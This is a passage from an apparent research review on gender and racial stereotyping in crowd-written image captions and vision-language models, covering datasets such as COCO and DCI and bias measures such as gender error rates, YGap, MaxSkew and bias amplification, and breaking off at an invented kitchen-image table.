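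Annotators left out a man's gender more often than a woman's. Bhargava and Forsyth took images in which four captions used words for the same gender and the fifth either did too or was neutral. The fifth was neutral for 39% of the men and 31% of the women, a difference far too large to be chance. This resembles what linguists call marking, as if annotators considered a woman's gender worth mentioning but thought "person" was enough for a man. Distance or helmets might explain some of the difference, if they obscure men in COCO more often than women. For groups, the difference was smaller and not quite significant.

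Captions that joined a man and a woman with "and" usually named the man first. Bhargava and Forsyth found 3,153 captions with phrases like "a man and a woman" and 385 with the opposite order. English speakers commonly use the man-first order, so readers can infer little from it about the people in the pictures.

### Can researchers take gender from captions?

Zhao and colleagues compared their direct labels with those from a rule in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), an influential study of gender bias in image recognition. The rule gives an image a gender if any caption contains "man" or "woman" and discards the image if both words occur. The direct labels agreed with the rule on 66.3% of the 5,413 images it labelled and disagreed on 1.4%. The remaining 32.3% could not reliably be given one gender.

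When both methods assign a single gender, they agree about 98% of the time, so captions seldom give the wrong gender for a clearly visible person. The problem is the 32.3% of images that should have had no label. In some, the person is too small to judge, and the gender word in the caption may well be a guess. Others show people of different genders but have captions that mention only one of them, which is an omission rather than a guess. Because the 32.3% includes both cases, it doesn't measure how often captions use an unwarranted gender word.

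The rule also missed many images. From the captions, it produced the correct label for only 3,591 of the 10,780 images to which Zhao and colleagues could assign one gender. Adding words like "boy" and "lady", excluding small figures and requiring several captions to mention a gender all helped, but every version of the rule remained inaccurate or incomplete.

Caption labels are good enough for a rough count of men and women in COCO, since they give much the same answer as direct labels, but they are risky for measuring how gender varies by context. If annotators call distant surfers men, for example, surfing will look more male than it is. Both the 90% figure for surfboards and Meister and colleagues' 70.8% for COCO rely on gender taken from captions. Tang and colleagues reduced the risk by using only images of one person and checking a sample, but their figures could still be somewhat too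 high.

Crowd-written captions can't be used to judge a model's gender words when nothing visible in the image supports them, because the caption writer's guess counts as the correct answer. If the writer guessed that a distant surfer was a man, a model that outputs "a man" will appear to be right.

The workers who labeled gender directly saw each person within the photograph, so a surfboard could influence them as it influences caption writers. But they were told to press an "unsure" button when a person was too small or unclear, and they did so for more than a quarter of the people. *BioPro* (2025), a study of debiasing that uses gender labels for COCO, reports 3,410 images marked "unsure", for example because the person is partly hidden or has their back to the camera. The share of human captions for these images that contain a gendered word would be a better measure of guessing than missing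 faces or disagreement among annotators.

### Newer collections of human captions

Most of this evidence comes from photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr by the mid-2010s, and from short captions or single names. Newer collections have much longer descriptions, but researchers have hardly examined how these assign gender.

For Densely Captioned Images (DCI), crowdworkers described whole photographs and their separate parts. According to *A Picture is Worth More Than 77 Text Tokens* (2023), about 80 people contributed regularly, after taking tests of their English and attention to detail. The developers reviewed samples of the work and tracked its length, speed and variety of vocabulary. A fluent, detailed description could do well on all of these checks even if the worker had only guessed that the person pictured was a "he".

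The nearest thing to a recent audit is *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026), which used DCI to test models. It found only 371 suitable images of a single person. A subset of 75 that kept the original gender balance had 45 men and 30 women, compared with 538 men and 267 women in the equivalent COCO subset. DCI may therefore be less skewed towards men, but the sample is small, and the study tested how models respond to examples, not whether DCI's annotators guessed gender.

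*DOCCI* (2024), a Google dataset with long descriptions of 14,847 images, is not much use for this question. Very few of the images show people, and the dataset's creators left out or blurred people's faces.

A search found no gender audit of DOCCI or of PixMo-Cap, a set of spoken image descriptions that a language model edited. An audit of PixMo-Cap would need the original transcripts as well as the finished captions, because a "he" could have come from the person describing the image or from the language model, which edited the text without seeing the image.

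## Why are these stereotypes hard to detect?

Anyone who compares the words "her boss" with image 8063007 can see that the annotator guessed. Readers can't detect other stereotyped captions this way, because each one is true and the bias lies in what annotators choose to mention across thousands of pictures.

### What a single caption can't show

The Flickr30K phrase "a girls basketball game" could reflect bias or just add useful detail. To find out, someone would have to gather pictures of girls' and boys' games and compare the captions. Van Miltenburg made this kind of comparison for the race of babies, but not for basketball.

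A text search for phrases such as "white baby", "Asian baby" and "African-American baby" found 14 images, two of which matched only because of a white baby stroller. In the other 12, annotators mentioned race in 60% of the captions for Asian babies, 40% for black babies and 20% for white babies. These percentages are too high, because the search finds an image only if at least one of its five annotators mentioned race. Van Miltenburg therefore looked at all 697 images with the word "baby" in a caption and sorted them by hand. Of these, 73 did not show a baby and 18 did not fit any of the three groups.

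| Baby in the picture | Images | Images where the search found a mention of race | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 504 | 5 | just under 1% |
| Asian | 66 | 3 | 4.5% |
| Black | 36 | 4 | 11% |

The difference between the shares for black and white babies is too large to be due to chance. The share for Asian babies is less reliable because it comes from three images, and some of their captions call the mother Asian rather than the baby. All three shares are minimums because the search would miss wording like "a baby with dark skin".

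The count is good evidence that these annotators treated white as the default for babies, but it can't show that any one annotator was prejudiced or that the pattern holds for adults. The method also works only when people can sort the photographs by appearance, as they could with the babies. Nobody can sort office photographs by the boss's gender, so a count of the word "boss" has no baseline.

Some patterns aren't tied to particular words and can be seen only by comparing several texts. For example, Messi Lee and colleagues (2025) found that four vision-language models wrote more uniform stories about women than about men.

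### True labels, biased selection

A description can be accurate and still biased if its writer mentions different true things about women and men. Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, found this in commercial services that give images short labels. They mainly studied Google Cloud Vision, using official portraits of members of the US Congress. Everyone in the portraits has the same job, wears business clothes and faces the camera.

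Crowdworkers helped test whether Google's labels were correct for 9,250 pictures that politicians had posted on Twitter. For each picture, they chose from five labels, some from Google's system and some taken at random from other pictures. They generally accepted Google's labels and rejected the random ones.

On the portraits, however, Google's system gave women an average of 5.3 labels for physical traits and men 1.8. It gave men an average of 4.7 occupation labels and women 3. These estimates are adjusted for age, race and party. The system labelled Senator Steve Daines an "official" and a "businessperson", and Congresswoman Lucille Roybal-Allard a "television presenter" with "black hair". Byteside's *AI bias isn't going away anytime soon* (2020), a news report on the study, lists "businessperson" and "official" among the labels that were more common for men. "Television presenter" was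 the only occupation that the system assigned to women more often than to men.

Schwemmer and colleagues' test for this kind of bias compares people who share a visible feature. An unbiased system would name the feature equally often for both genders:

P(label | feature visible, woman) = P(label | feature visible, man)

Google's system failed this test for hair. Women were only about 1.1 times as likely as men to have visible hair, but the system gave the label "hairstyle" to more than half of the women and hardly any of the men. Someone who checked the labels one at a time would approve "hairstyle" every time. They would also overlook the people the system missed. In the Twitter pictures, it detected 45% of the men that the workers saw and only 26% of the women.

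The other two services, Amazon Rekognition and Microsoft Azure Computer Vision, showed similar biases, but some of their labels were wrong, which makes them much easier to catch. Amazon's service labelled some congresswomen "teen" and "kid", although the youngest member was 34. Microsoft's returned "cake" and "kitchen" for portraits that contained neither.

The systems behind these results have since changed, and Google has removed the feature that identified people as men or women. A search found no repeat of the Congress study with generative vision-language models. The nearest equivalent is in *VisBias* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025), where several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, described 700 photographs of people in seven occupations, with equal numbers of men and women in each. GPT-4o used "hair", "styled" and "blouse" disproportionately for women, and "tie", "suit"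 and "beard" for men. Gemini used "doctor" disproportionately for men.

This partly resembles the Congress result, but Huang and colleagues compared word frequencies without allowing for what each photograph showed, and the people in them may really have worn blouses and ties. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024) reduces this problem by using matched images of different groups. Words typical of one open model's text about young women included "dainty" and "pretty", while those for young men included "computer-savvy" and "trustworthy". The studies show that the bias persisted beyond the labelling services, but all of these models are old by now, so the studies don't show how strong it is today.

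### When annotators share the assumption

Dataset makers often treat agreement among annotators as a sign of quality. A common measure is kappa,

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is how often annotators agree and P_e is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose annotators have to mark whether the person on the left or the right of each photograph is the boss, and all of them always choose the man. Kappa would be 1, the highest possible score, even if no photograph showed anyone's rank. This is what van Miltenburg meant in warning that stereotypes may make the data "consistently biased".

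Asking people directly to look for bias doesn't fully solve the problem. For *Towards Fair Rankings* (2025), crowdworkers judged whether documents were biased towards men, biased towards women or neutral. They had detailed instructions with examples, and the researchers discarded the answers of anyone who got more than a fifth of the test questions wrong. Agreement between the crowdworkers, measured by kappa, was still only 0.575, which is usually considered moderate.

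Like agreement, accuracy can mislead. In *To "See" is to Stereotype*, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2020) placed pictures of people on backgrounds that people associate with men or with women, and gave them to five commercial tagging systems. Only two systems could recognize both the background and the person's gender. Of those two, the one that was more accurate on gender also produced output more like human stereotyping, so a developer choosing between them by accuracy would have picked the more stereotyped system.

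### Captions leave out what seems normal

People seldom describe bananas as yellow, because bananas usually are, and they may not mention a bicycle that seems unimportant to the scene. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) studied this habit of omission, known as reporting bias, by comparing COCO's object labels with what annotators mentioned. Of 73 kinds of object, the most under-reported appeared in captions only about half as often as in the pictures. Many of the unmentioned objects were small, though, so seeming normal does not explain every omission.

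Misra and colleagues trained a model to separate what a picture shows from what people mention. For a given image and word,

P(mentioned) = P(mentioned | present) × P(present) + P(mentioned | absent) × P(absent)

The first term covers omissions, such as when annotators don't mention that a banana is yellow. The second covers mentions of things the picture doesn't show. It could in principle include an unwarranted inference such as "boss", but the study concentrated on omissions. The researchers were also able to check their model's estimates against COCO's object labels, but no such labels exist for rank.

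Reporting bias distorts estimates of what pictures show when those estimates rely on captions alone. In the baby search, the captions revealed the baby's race in 12 images, and five of those babies (42%) were white. In the pictures themselves, 83% of the babies in the three groups were white. The same distortion could occur with gender. If annotators write "female surgeon" for women but only "surgeon" for men, a keyword count may find more women surgeons than men even when most of the surgeons pictured are men.

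### Quality scores can miss or reward bias

Developers usually compare captioning models with automatic scores. Older scores, such as CIDEr, measure how many words and phrases a caption shares with human captions of the same image. If those captions contain "her boss", a model can score higher by writing "her boss" too. CLIPScore, a newer score, needs no human captions. It uses CLIP to rate how well a caption fits an image, so it depends on whatever associations CLIP learned from web text.

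Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, tested both kinds of score on 92,049 images of men and women. The images covered 179 concepts: 88 professions, 52 activities and 39 objects. Each image had two captions that differed only in gender, such as "a woman who is a dentist" and "a man who is a dentist". For each gender and concept, the researchers calculated

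accuracy = (number of images where the correct caption scores higher) / (number of images)

In one study, a score counted as biased on a concept if its accuracy differed significantly between images of women and images of men. CLIPScore was biased on 55% of the concepts. For example, it was more accurate on images of women for "washing" and "necklace", and on images of men for "miner" and "basketball".

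The word-matching scores showed no bias in any case, but the test's design guaranteed this. The reference caption always stated the correct gender, as in "a photo of a woman who is a dentist", so the correct caption always matched it better. The test therefore can't show whether the scores are biased when they use human captions whose writers guessed the gender.

Qiu and colleagues also corrected the mistaken uses of "man" and "woman" in a captioning model's output. On COCO, the average CLIPScore hardly changed, from 76.3 to 76.2, while CIDEr rose from 132.2 to 147.0. A developer who looked only at CLIPScore would not have noticed the correction. Using CLIPScore as a training reward raised the model's rate of gender errors on the researchers' own images from 6.3% to 6.8%. On COCO the rate went from 1.4% to 1.6%, which is within the margin of error.

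### Why keyword searches miss authority

Researchers can search millions of captions for words like "man" and "woman", but authority depends on who does what to whom. Two of the captions for image 8063007 contain "her boss". A program that counts gender words near "boss" would find only female words in them and could count them as examples of women in charge, although both captions make the woman the subordinate. The caption about "a manager" and "an employee" has no gender words. A caption could also convey rank without any job titles, through a verb such as "scolds".

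Grammar helps only a little in detecting these stereotypes, because the subject of a sentence is not always the more powerful person. In "A worker is being scolded by her boss", the subject is the worker, so a program that assumes the subject has more power would misread the caption.

Word lists can also miss gender, because a caption can suggest a gender without using "he" or "she". Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, collected 316 phrases such as "a chiseled jawline". They asked 304 people in the United States how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has each feature. For 53% of the phrases, the ratings were significantly higher for one gender than for the others.

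The exact percentage depends on which phrases the researchers chose. Among phrases that people had written while looking at faces, those rated more likely for women tended to be rated less likely for men (a correlation of −0.61), whereas among phrases taken from novels, the two ratings tended to rise together (0.27). Participants also saw each phrase on its own, but the rest of a caption might strengthen or weaken the phrase's association with a gender.

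### Can language models do better?

A language model can work out from a whole sentence who is scolding whom, so researchers increasingly use one to judge bias. Its judgments broadly match people's. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini agreed with two human annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found that a judge model's bias scores generally rose with people's but covered a narrower range.

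*Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) tested whether gender words themselves influenced the judge. Replacing words like "man" and "woman" with neutral ones such as "human" left the findings almost unchanged, with correlations of about 0.99. Switching to another judge changed the findings more, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.81.

These three studies judged text alone. In *Bias in the Picture* (Narayanan, Khazaie and Raza, 2025), GPT-4o scored 15 models' answers to questions about news photographs. It also saw the photographs, and was told to penalize stereotypes without visible support. Models with higher scores for faithfulness to the image tended, if anything, to have higher bias scores too, so a check for faithfulness can't replace a check for bias. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that the judge has biases from its own training. The judge may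 also favour its own writing. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) gives an example in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rated its own captions more highly than other models rated them.

Agreement with people is also a limited test of a judge. If most people assume that the man in a picture is the boss, a judge that assumes the same will agree with them. However, models' associations only partly match people's. When Wan and colleagues put their questions to 16 language models, the best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.67, and the models generally matched people less well on phrases about men.

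When language models judge which character has more authority, the result can depend on which model is the judge. *From Individuals to Interactions* (Xu and Wang, 2025) had six models write stories about a man and a woman, then asked other language models which character had the higher status. Among the GPT-4o stories where a judge saw a difference, one judge ranked the woman higher in 57% and another in 63%. In the same stories, the men and women were grammatical subjects almost equally often. For two of the six models, one judge gave men the higher status slightly more often, while the other gave it to women more often.

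## How is stereotyping in captions and answers measured?

Researchers count captions that give a person the wrong gender, check captions for words that the picture doesn't support, and compare how a model answers questions about men and women or ranks photographs of them. They also use scores such as bias amplification and leakage to compare a model's captions with human ones and see whether training has strengthened a stereotype.

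### Gender error rates

Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Women also Snowboard*, scored captioning models by how often a gender word contradicted the image's label. For each gender,

error rate = (images whose caption gives the wrong gender) / (all images of that gender)

A standard model trained on COCO gave the wrong gender 12.8% of the time overall, but 34% of the time for women and 4% for men. The overall figure mostly reflected the men because the test images showed about three men for every woman. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women, the same model's error rate was 19.3%.

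A caption without a gender word does not count as an error, because Burns and colleagues wanted models to write "person" when they could not determine someone's gender. But a model that always writes "person" has an error rate of zero for both women and men, so it appears perfectly accurate and fair. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also report how often the captions gave the right gender or none. The table compares the standard model with a version they trained to rely on the person rather than the surroundings.

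| People pictured | Model | Right gender | Wrong gender | No gender word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Standard | 46% | 34% | 20% |
| Women | Modified | 57% | 13% | 30% |
| Men | Standard | 75% | 4% | 21% |
| Men | Modified | 59% | 5% | 36% |

The modified model was right more often and wrong less often for women, but for men it mostly replaced correct gender words with neutral ones. This difference would not be visible from the error rates alone.

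Burns and colleagues also measured how far the three outcomes for women differ from those for men, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when they match. It fell from 0.121 to 0.018, but the model that always writes "person" would also score zero. That model does badly only on another of their tests, which counts "person" as correct only if few of the five COCO annotators mentioned gender. A model scores well on that test by writing like the annotators, even where they guessed.

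Xiang and colleagues still count neutral captions as correct, but also report a reveal rate, the share of captions that mention gender at all. Their bias score is the error rate for men minus the error rate for women. For six open models captioning COCO images, it ranged from −1.7 to 0.2 percentage points. They also tested the models on *VisoGender* (2023), a set of photographs of people at work, where a model has to choose between "his" and "her" in phrases like "the doctor and his/her patient". On the photographs of two people, the scores ranged from −45 to 36 points, so a model can look unbiased on one task and strongly biased on another.

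Xiang and colleagues also report that three of the models changed direction between COCO and DCI, the set of densely captioned images. This evidence is weak because their DCI test set has 119 images of each gender, and each of the three models had a DCI score of 0.84 points in one direction or the other, a difference that a single image can produce.

A model can also predict the correct gender word from the wrong evidence. Burns and colleagues covered one small square of an image at a time to find which one most affected the standard model's prediction of "man" or "woman". That square was on the person only 43% of the time, compared with 21% for a square chosen at random.

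Even when it is zero, the gender error rate leaves most stereotyping unmeasured, because it counts only captions that get the person's gender wrong. "A woman takes notes for her boss" counts as correct whenever the person is a woman, whether or not the picture shows a boss.

### Locating a harm in four stages

Wang and colleagues looked beyond gender words and proposed several measures for each of their five types of representational harm, which include stereotyping and demeaning. They tested the measures by running VinVL, then a leading captioning system, on 17,360 image-caption pairs from COCO and 14,560 from Conceptual Captions.

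They compare up to four descriptions of each image:

- human labels, which list what people marked in the picture
- system labels, which list what VinVL's vision component detected
- human captions
- system captions, which VinVL wrote

Suppose that VinVL captions the whiteboard photograph "A manager shows a chart to his assistant". If "manager" is missing from the human labels, it could have come from the human captions or from any part of VinVL. If it is also missing from the system labels, the vision component did not introduce it, which leaves the human captions and the language component. If the human captions don't contain it either, Wang and colleagues conclude that the system as a whole produced it. This rules out only the captions of that photograph, because the model could still have learned to call such men managers from human captions of other photographs.

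To compare captions with labels, software broke each caption into objects, attributes and relationships, and matched every word to its most common meaning in the dictionary database WordNet. This caused some errors, such as treating "controller" as an accountant when the caption meant a video-game device.

Their first measure of stereotyping is whether a caption contains words that should not be there: words for things no picture can show, such as most occupations and moods; words more specific than the labels justify; and words for things that could be seen but are not in the picture. At least one such word appeared in 11,328 of VinVL's captions for COCO (65%) and 11,539 of its captions for Conceptual Captions (79%). In COCO, 68% of the cases involved things missing from the picture, 23% things no picture can show, and 9% excessive detail.

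Wang and colleagues call these figures upper bounds, and they are probably far too high as estimates of stereotyping. The method counts "street" as too specific if the label was "road", and counts an object as absent if the labellers overlooked it. To find the likelier stereotypes, the researchers picked out words associated with a social group, using

max over groups of [P(group, word) − P(group) × P(word)]

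which is zero if the word occurs equally often with every group. They kept words that scored above 0.005, put the most frequent errors first and left the final judgement to a human reader. The 23% would include "manager" and "boss", but it combines them with words for mood, ethnicity, attractiveness and many actions. It doesn't show how often VinVL invented a rank, or for whom.

Another measure, for accurate captions, compares how often they mention the same visible object for men and for women, after allowing for the size and position of everything in the picture. Captions mentioned ties less often for women and dresses less often for men. Sometimes this was reasonable, as when a dress belonged to someone in the background of a picture of a man. The researchers considered the 500 most common kinds of object and found a gender difference for 23. However, 500 ordinary tests at the 95% level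 would produce about 25 differences by chance. Some kinds may have had too little data to test, but the number 23 is not in itself evidence of stereotyping.

To find demeaning captions, Wang and colleagues searched for words on lists of offensive terms and judgements. Because many words have both harmless and offensive meanings, they gave a best estimate with lower and upper bounds. By the best estimate, none of VinVL's COCO captions contained a demeaning word, but the upper bound was 977. For Conceptual Captions, the best estimate was 28 captions, with bounds of 7 and 613. For the human COCO captions, it was 58, with bounds of 13 and 2,492.

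They also searched for four known insults, such as calling a Black man a boy or a woman a girl. VinVL's captions contained 27 cases on COCO and 45 on Conceptual Captions, while the human COCO captions contained 178. Calling a woman a girl was the most common insult in both datasets. The noun "female" referred to a woman in 33 of the human COCO captions and none of VinVL's. In Conceptual Captions, it did so in nine human captions and two of VinVL's.

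By these counts, VinVL's captions were less demeaning than human ones, probably because they were less varied. COCO also has five human captions for each image, which gives people more chances to use a demeaning word. Leaving people out of captions can also be demeaning, but there was no significant difference in how often VinVL failed to mention people with darker and lighter skin.

### YGap

YGap measures bias in a model's answers rather than its captions. Researchers show the model pictures of men and women and ask a question whose wording doesn't mention gender, such as "Is this person selfish?" The model chooses "Yes", "No" or "Unsure", and

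YGap = (share of "Yes" answers for men) − (share of "Yes" answers for women)

If a model answers "Yes" for 62 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, YGap is 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12. A positive value means the model answers "Yes" more often for men, and a negative value means more often for women. With only 100 people in each group, a gap of 0.12 could easily be chance (z is about 1.7), so the measure needs many images.

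*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) measures how models attribute traits, skills and occupations to men and women. It averages the probability a model assigns to "Yes" instead of counting answers, so it can detect differences too small to change the chosen answer. The researchers phrased their questions in many ways, because the wording may affect a model's answers, and called a model biased on a trait only if the difference between men and women was significant at the 0.1% level.

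The researchers also tried to keep other differences between the pictures from being mistaken for gender bias. If more of the men wore suits, for example, a model that rated people in suits as more capable would seem to favour men. The researchers removed pictures in which another model could recognize a job, and in two of the datasets they cropped the image around the person, which removes much of the background but leaves clothing such as suits visible.

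YGap does not distinguish "No" from "Unsure", so a model that answered "No" for every woman and "Unsure" for every man would score zero. Averaging over questions can also hide bias, since a gap of 0.12 on "carpenter" and one of −0.12 on "nurse" cancel out. The questions also concern one person at a time, so they cannot show which person a model would take for the boss in a picture of two people.

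### MaxSkew

MaxSkew applies to models such as CLIP, which rank images by how well they match a phrase. It came from recruitment software. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, used it to check whether LinkedIn's search results for job candidates had the desired mix of men and women. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) applied it to images ranked by a phrase. For the top *k* results,

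MaxSkew@k = max over genders of ln(actual share / desired share)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose someone searches a collection with equal numbers of men and women for "a photo of a doctor", and seven of the top ten pictures show men. The score for men is ln(0.7/0.5), about 0.34, and for women it is ln(0.3/0.5), about −0.51. MaxSkew is the larger value, 0.34. It would be zero for five men and five women, and about 0.69 for ten people of the same gender.

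Seven women and three men would also score 0.34, so MaxSkew doesn't show which gender the results favour. *VisoGender* adds a signed measure, Bias@K, which is positive when the results lean towards men. MaxSkew also can't fall below zero, so chance alone raises it. About a third of random draws of ten pictures from a gender-balanced collection would contain at least seven people of one gender.

Geyik and colleagues point out that the result depends on *k*. It also depends on the desired share, which they let the user set, for example to match the qualified candidates, a legal requirement or a voluntary commitment. Studies of CLIP usually choose an equal split between men and women because "a doctor" doesn't specify a gender. That is a judgement about what search results ought to look like, and someone who wanted them to match the profession's gender balance would get a different score from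 the same ten pictures.

Association scores compare CLIP's embeddings directly, so they do not require choosing *k*. But with real photographs they have the same problem as YGap and MaxSkew, because pictures of men and women differ in more than gender.

### Gender artifacts

Meister and colleagues call a visual cue a "gender artifact" if it correlates with gender labels in a dataset, a classifier can learn it, and a person can understand it. They covered parts of each image and also trained their gender classifier on much simpler versions of the images. A score of 50% is no better than guessing.

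| What the classifier received from COCO | Score |
|---|---|
| The background, with the person's silhouette blanked out | 79.6% |
| A list of the objects present | 75.4% |
| The person's silhouette alone | 74.8% |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| The image reduced to 7 by 7 pixels | 59.2% |
| A rectangle showing the person's size and position | 58.0% |

Skateboards, ties and snowboards were among the objects most typical of men, and hair dryers, handbags and teddy bears among those most typical of women. The cues extend beyond a few stereotyped objects, since a classifier given only whether each of ten randomly chosen kinds of object was present still scored 58.0%.

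Meister and colleagues conclude that a model's "gender prediction" may mean little, since the model could be guessing from who usually carries an object such as an umbrella. They do not claim that every artifact is harmful or that every model will use it. The same doubt applies to bias scores, because a model that answers differently for men and women may be reacting to gender or to any of these artifacts.

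### How much do small changes move the scores?

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* by changing the pictures in four collections of gender-labelled photographs (COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE) and measuring the bias again.

The paper first confirmed that other features predict gender. With equal numbers of men and women, a classifier given only a list of detected objects identified the gender label in COCO-gender with 76.3% accuracy. In the other collections, accuracy ranged from 70.6% to 81.3%. In COCO-gender, accuracy was 60.9% using backgrounds, 56.3% using colour and 51.0% using lighting, which is close to guessing. However, some of the detected objects were clothes. The paper's example of an object list includes a skirt, which people also use as a cue to perceive gender.

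Next they altered one feature at a time. They shifted the colours, changed the brightness, blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the objects, or blurred the background. People who looked at a sample of the altered pictures still gave the original gender label at least 99.5% of the time. For each change, the researchers calculated

Δ = 100 × |(original score − new score) / original score|

Blacking out 10% of the objects changed YGap by 20% on average for LLaVA-OneVision, a generative model, and MaxSkew by 17% for a version of CLIP. Even the weakest alterations changed the scores by up to 175% in generative models and 43% in contrastive ones. Stronger blurring raised these maximums to 203% and 51%. Changes in lighting, which barely predicts gender, usually had little effect. Across all the tests, features that predicted gender better tended to change the scores more, with a correlation of 0.31 for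 generative models and 0.54 for contrastive ones.

Hirota and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks measure reactions to spurious features rather than gender bias. The scores in the appendix to *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* support a milder conclusion. The 175% is a change in YGap from −0.0092 to −0.0253, or from about one percentage point to two and a half. These values are small partly because each covers questions about many traits, skills and jobs, and opposite gaps can cancel out. The 43% is a rise in average MaxSkew from 0.18 to 0.25, roughly the difference between 60% and 64% of the top thousand pictures showing the same gender.

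The direction of the bias was also stable. The researchers excluded cases where YGap was almost zero to begin with. In the remaining 19 combinations of a generative model and a collection, no alteration reversed the sign of YGap. The benchmarks were therefore fairly reliable for determining which gender got more "Yes" answers, but not how many more.

The bias scores were least reliable for ranking models. On FACET, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased model to the second most biased when the researchers blacked out objects in the images. But the original scores of the three least biased models were within 0.0007 of one another, so a small change could reorder them.

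The paper's explanation doesn't fully cover the results for the contrastive models. Blacking out 10% of the objects lowered MaxSkew in all 20 combinations of model and collection, which suggests that objects contributed to the measured bias. But the weakest background blur raised MaxSkew in all 20. The backgrounds may have been hiding some of the bias, or the blur may have drawn attention to the person.

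All the generative models in the study had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and newer or larger ones may be less sensitive. The study used whole photographs to reflect how people use these models, so its figures don't show how much context affected the original YGap study, which filtered its pictures and cropped some of them.

### The proposed remedy

Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a benchmark without spurious features. Nobody can label and balance every colour and background, and removing everything that correlates with gender could also remove useful information. One alternative is to use generated images. *SocialCounterfactuals* (2023) calculates MaxSkew on sets of them that show, for example, construction workers of different races and genders. This gives researchers more control over the surroundings, but an image generator has stereotypes of its own and may change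 more than they asked for.

They recommend publishing Δ next to every bias score. In their example, a model with a YGap of 0.05 and an average Δ of 10% is "more reliably unbiased" than one with a YGap of 0.03 and a Δ of 50%. They also suggest a combined score,

β = bias × (1 + αΔ)

where α sets how much instability counts, and a higher β is worse.

Reporting Δ is useful, but the example is unconvincing. If the scores move by 10% and 50%, the first model's YGap lies between 0.045 and 0.055 and the second's between 0.015 and 0.045, so the second is never more biased than the first. The second model also has the better combined score, 0.045 against 0.055, when Δ is a fraction and α is 1. The first model has the better combined score only if α is greater than 2. Δ also becomes very large when the original score is near zero, which penalizes the models with the least measured bias. Publishing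 the score before and after each change would avoid both problems.

### Is responding to context an error?

Suppose a model answers "Yes" when asked whether a person is suited to nursing for 60% of people in kitchens and 40% of people elsewhere, whatever their gender. If half the women in a collection but only a fifth of the men are in kitchens, the model will answer "Yes" for 50% of the women and 44% of the men. YGap is then −0.06, although the model treats men and women in the same surroundings identically. Hirota and colleagues would call the kitchen a spurious feature and the −0.06 a distortion.

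In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) give a reason to disagree. They discuss a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. Women more often applied to competitive departments, and the gap vanished when men and women were compared within each department. A common analysis separates the direct effect of sex on admission from its indirect effect through the choice of department. Hirota and colleagues separate gender from surroundings in the same way.

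Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that this treats sex as a bodily trait that causes social effects. In their view, many of these supposed effects are part of what being a woman means socially. They don't discuss photographs, but their argument also applies to the kitchen in one. If people associate women with kitchens and kitchens with caring work, an analysis that removes the kitchen also removes part of the stereotype.

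The right analysis depends on what the researcher wants to know. Comparing men and women in the same surroundings shows whether the model reacts to the person's gender. Comparing all the pictures shows which group gets more "nurse" answers, whatever the reason, and in the example that group is women.

A model that relies on context to choose a gender word is making an error, because a kitchen doesn't show whether the person in it is a woman. The same is true of many YGap questions, since no photograph shows whether someone is selfish. In one of Hirota and colleagues' examples, a model's answer about whether a person could become a salesperson changed from "No" to "Yes" when the researchers blurred the background, though the picture supported neither answer. The share of questions that a model answers with "Yes" or "No" instead of "Unsure" would measure such unwarranted inferences directly,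 without any gender labels. In the original YGap study, no family of models averaged more than 31% "Unsure" answers.

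## How do captioning models learn stereotypes, and do they amplify them?

Training rewards a captioning model for predicting the next word in the annotator's caption, regardless of what evidence it uses. Suppose a photograph shows someone at a stove, seen from behind, and the annotator wrote "A woman is cooking". The person's hair or build may help the model predict "woman". The kitchen also helps if captions of kitchen pictures contain "woman" more often than "man", so training strengthens the model's use of both.

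The same process also works in reverse. Once the caption contains "woman", the model is more likely to write "cooking", even if the person is only standing near the stove.

Ordinary tests reveal little of these habits because the test images usually come from the same collection as the training images, so kitchens are associated with the same gender words in both. Tang and colleagues therefore selected 500 COCO test images of women and 500 of men so that each kind of object appeared about equally often with both. The captioning models they tried gave the wrong gender for 7.7% of people on average in the ordinary test set and 12.1% in the balanced one. Part of this rise occurred because the balanced set has a larger share of women, whom the models misgendered more often than men (16.7% against 7.7%). With one woman for every three men, the same rates would give an overall error of about 10%,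 so the loss of object cues probably explains only about half of the increase.

Rewarding a model for resembling human captions can raise its error rate for women. Tang and colleagues also tested four models after extra training to maximize CIDEr, a score based on phrases shared with human captions. In three of them, the error rate for women rose by an average of 5.1 percentage points. In the fourth, it fell, but the error rate for men rose.

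### How a model can amplify a pattern it has learned correctly

Bias amplification means that a model's output links gender to another concept more strongly than its training data does. This can happen even when the model has learned every probability correctly. In an invented example, 100 kitchen images each show one person, whom the annotators called a woman in 70 images and a man in 30. Gender is visible in 60 of the images, and the proportion of women is the same in those 60 as in the other 40.

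| Images | Number | Annotators wrote "woman" | Model writes "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender visible | 60 | 42 | 42 |
| Gender unclear | 40 | 28 | 40 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 82 |

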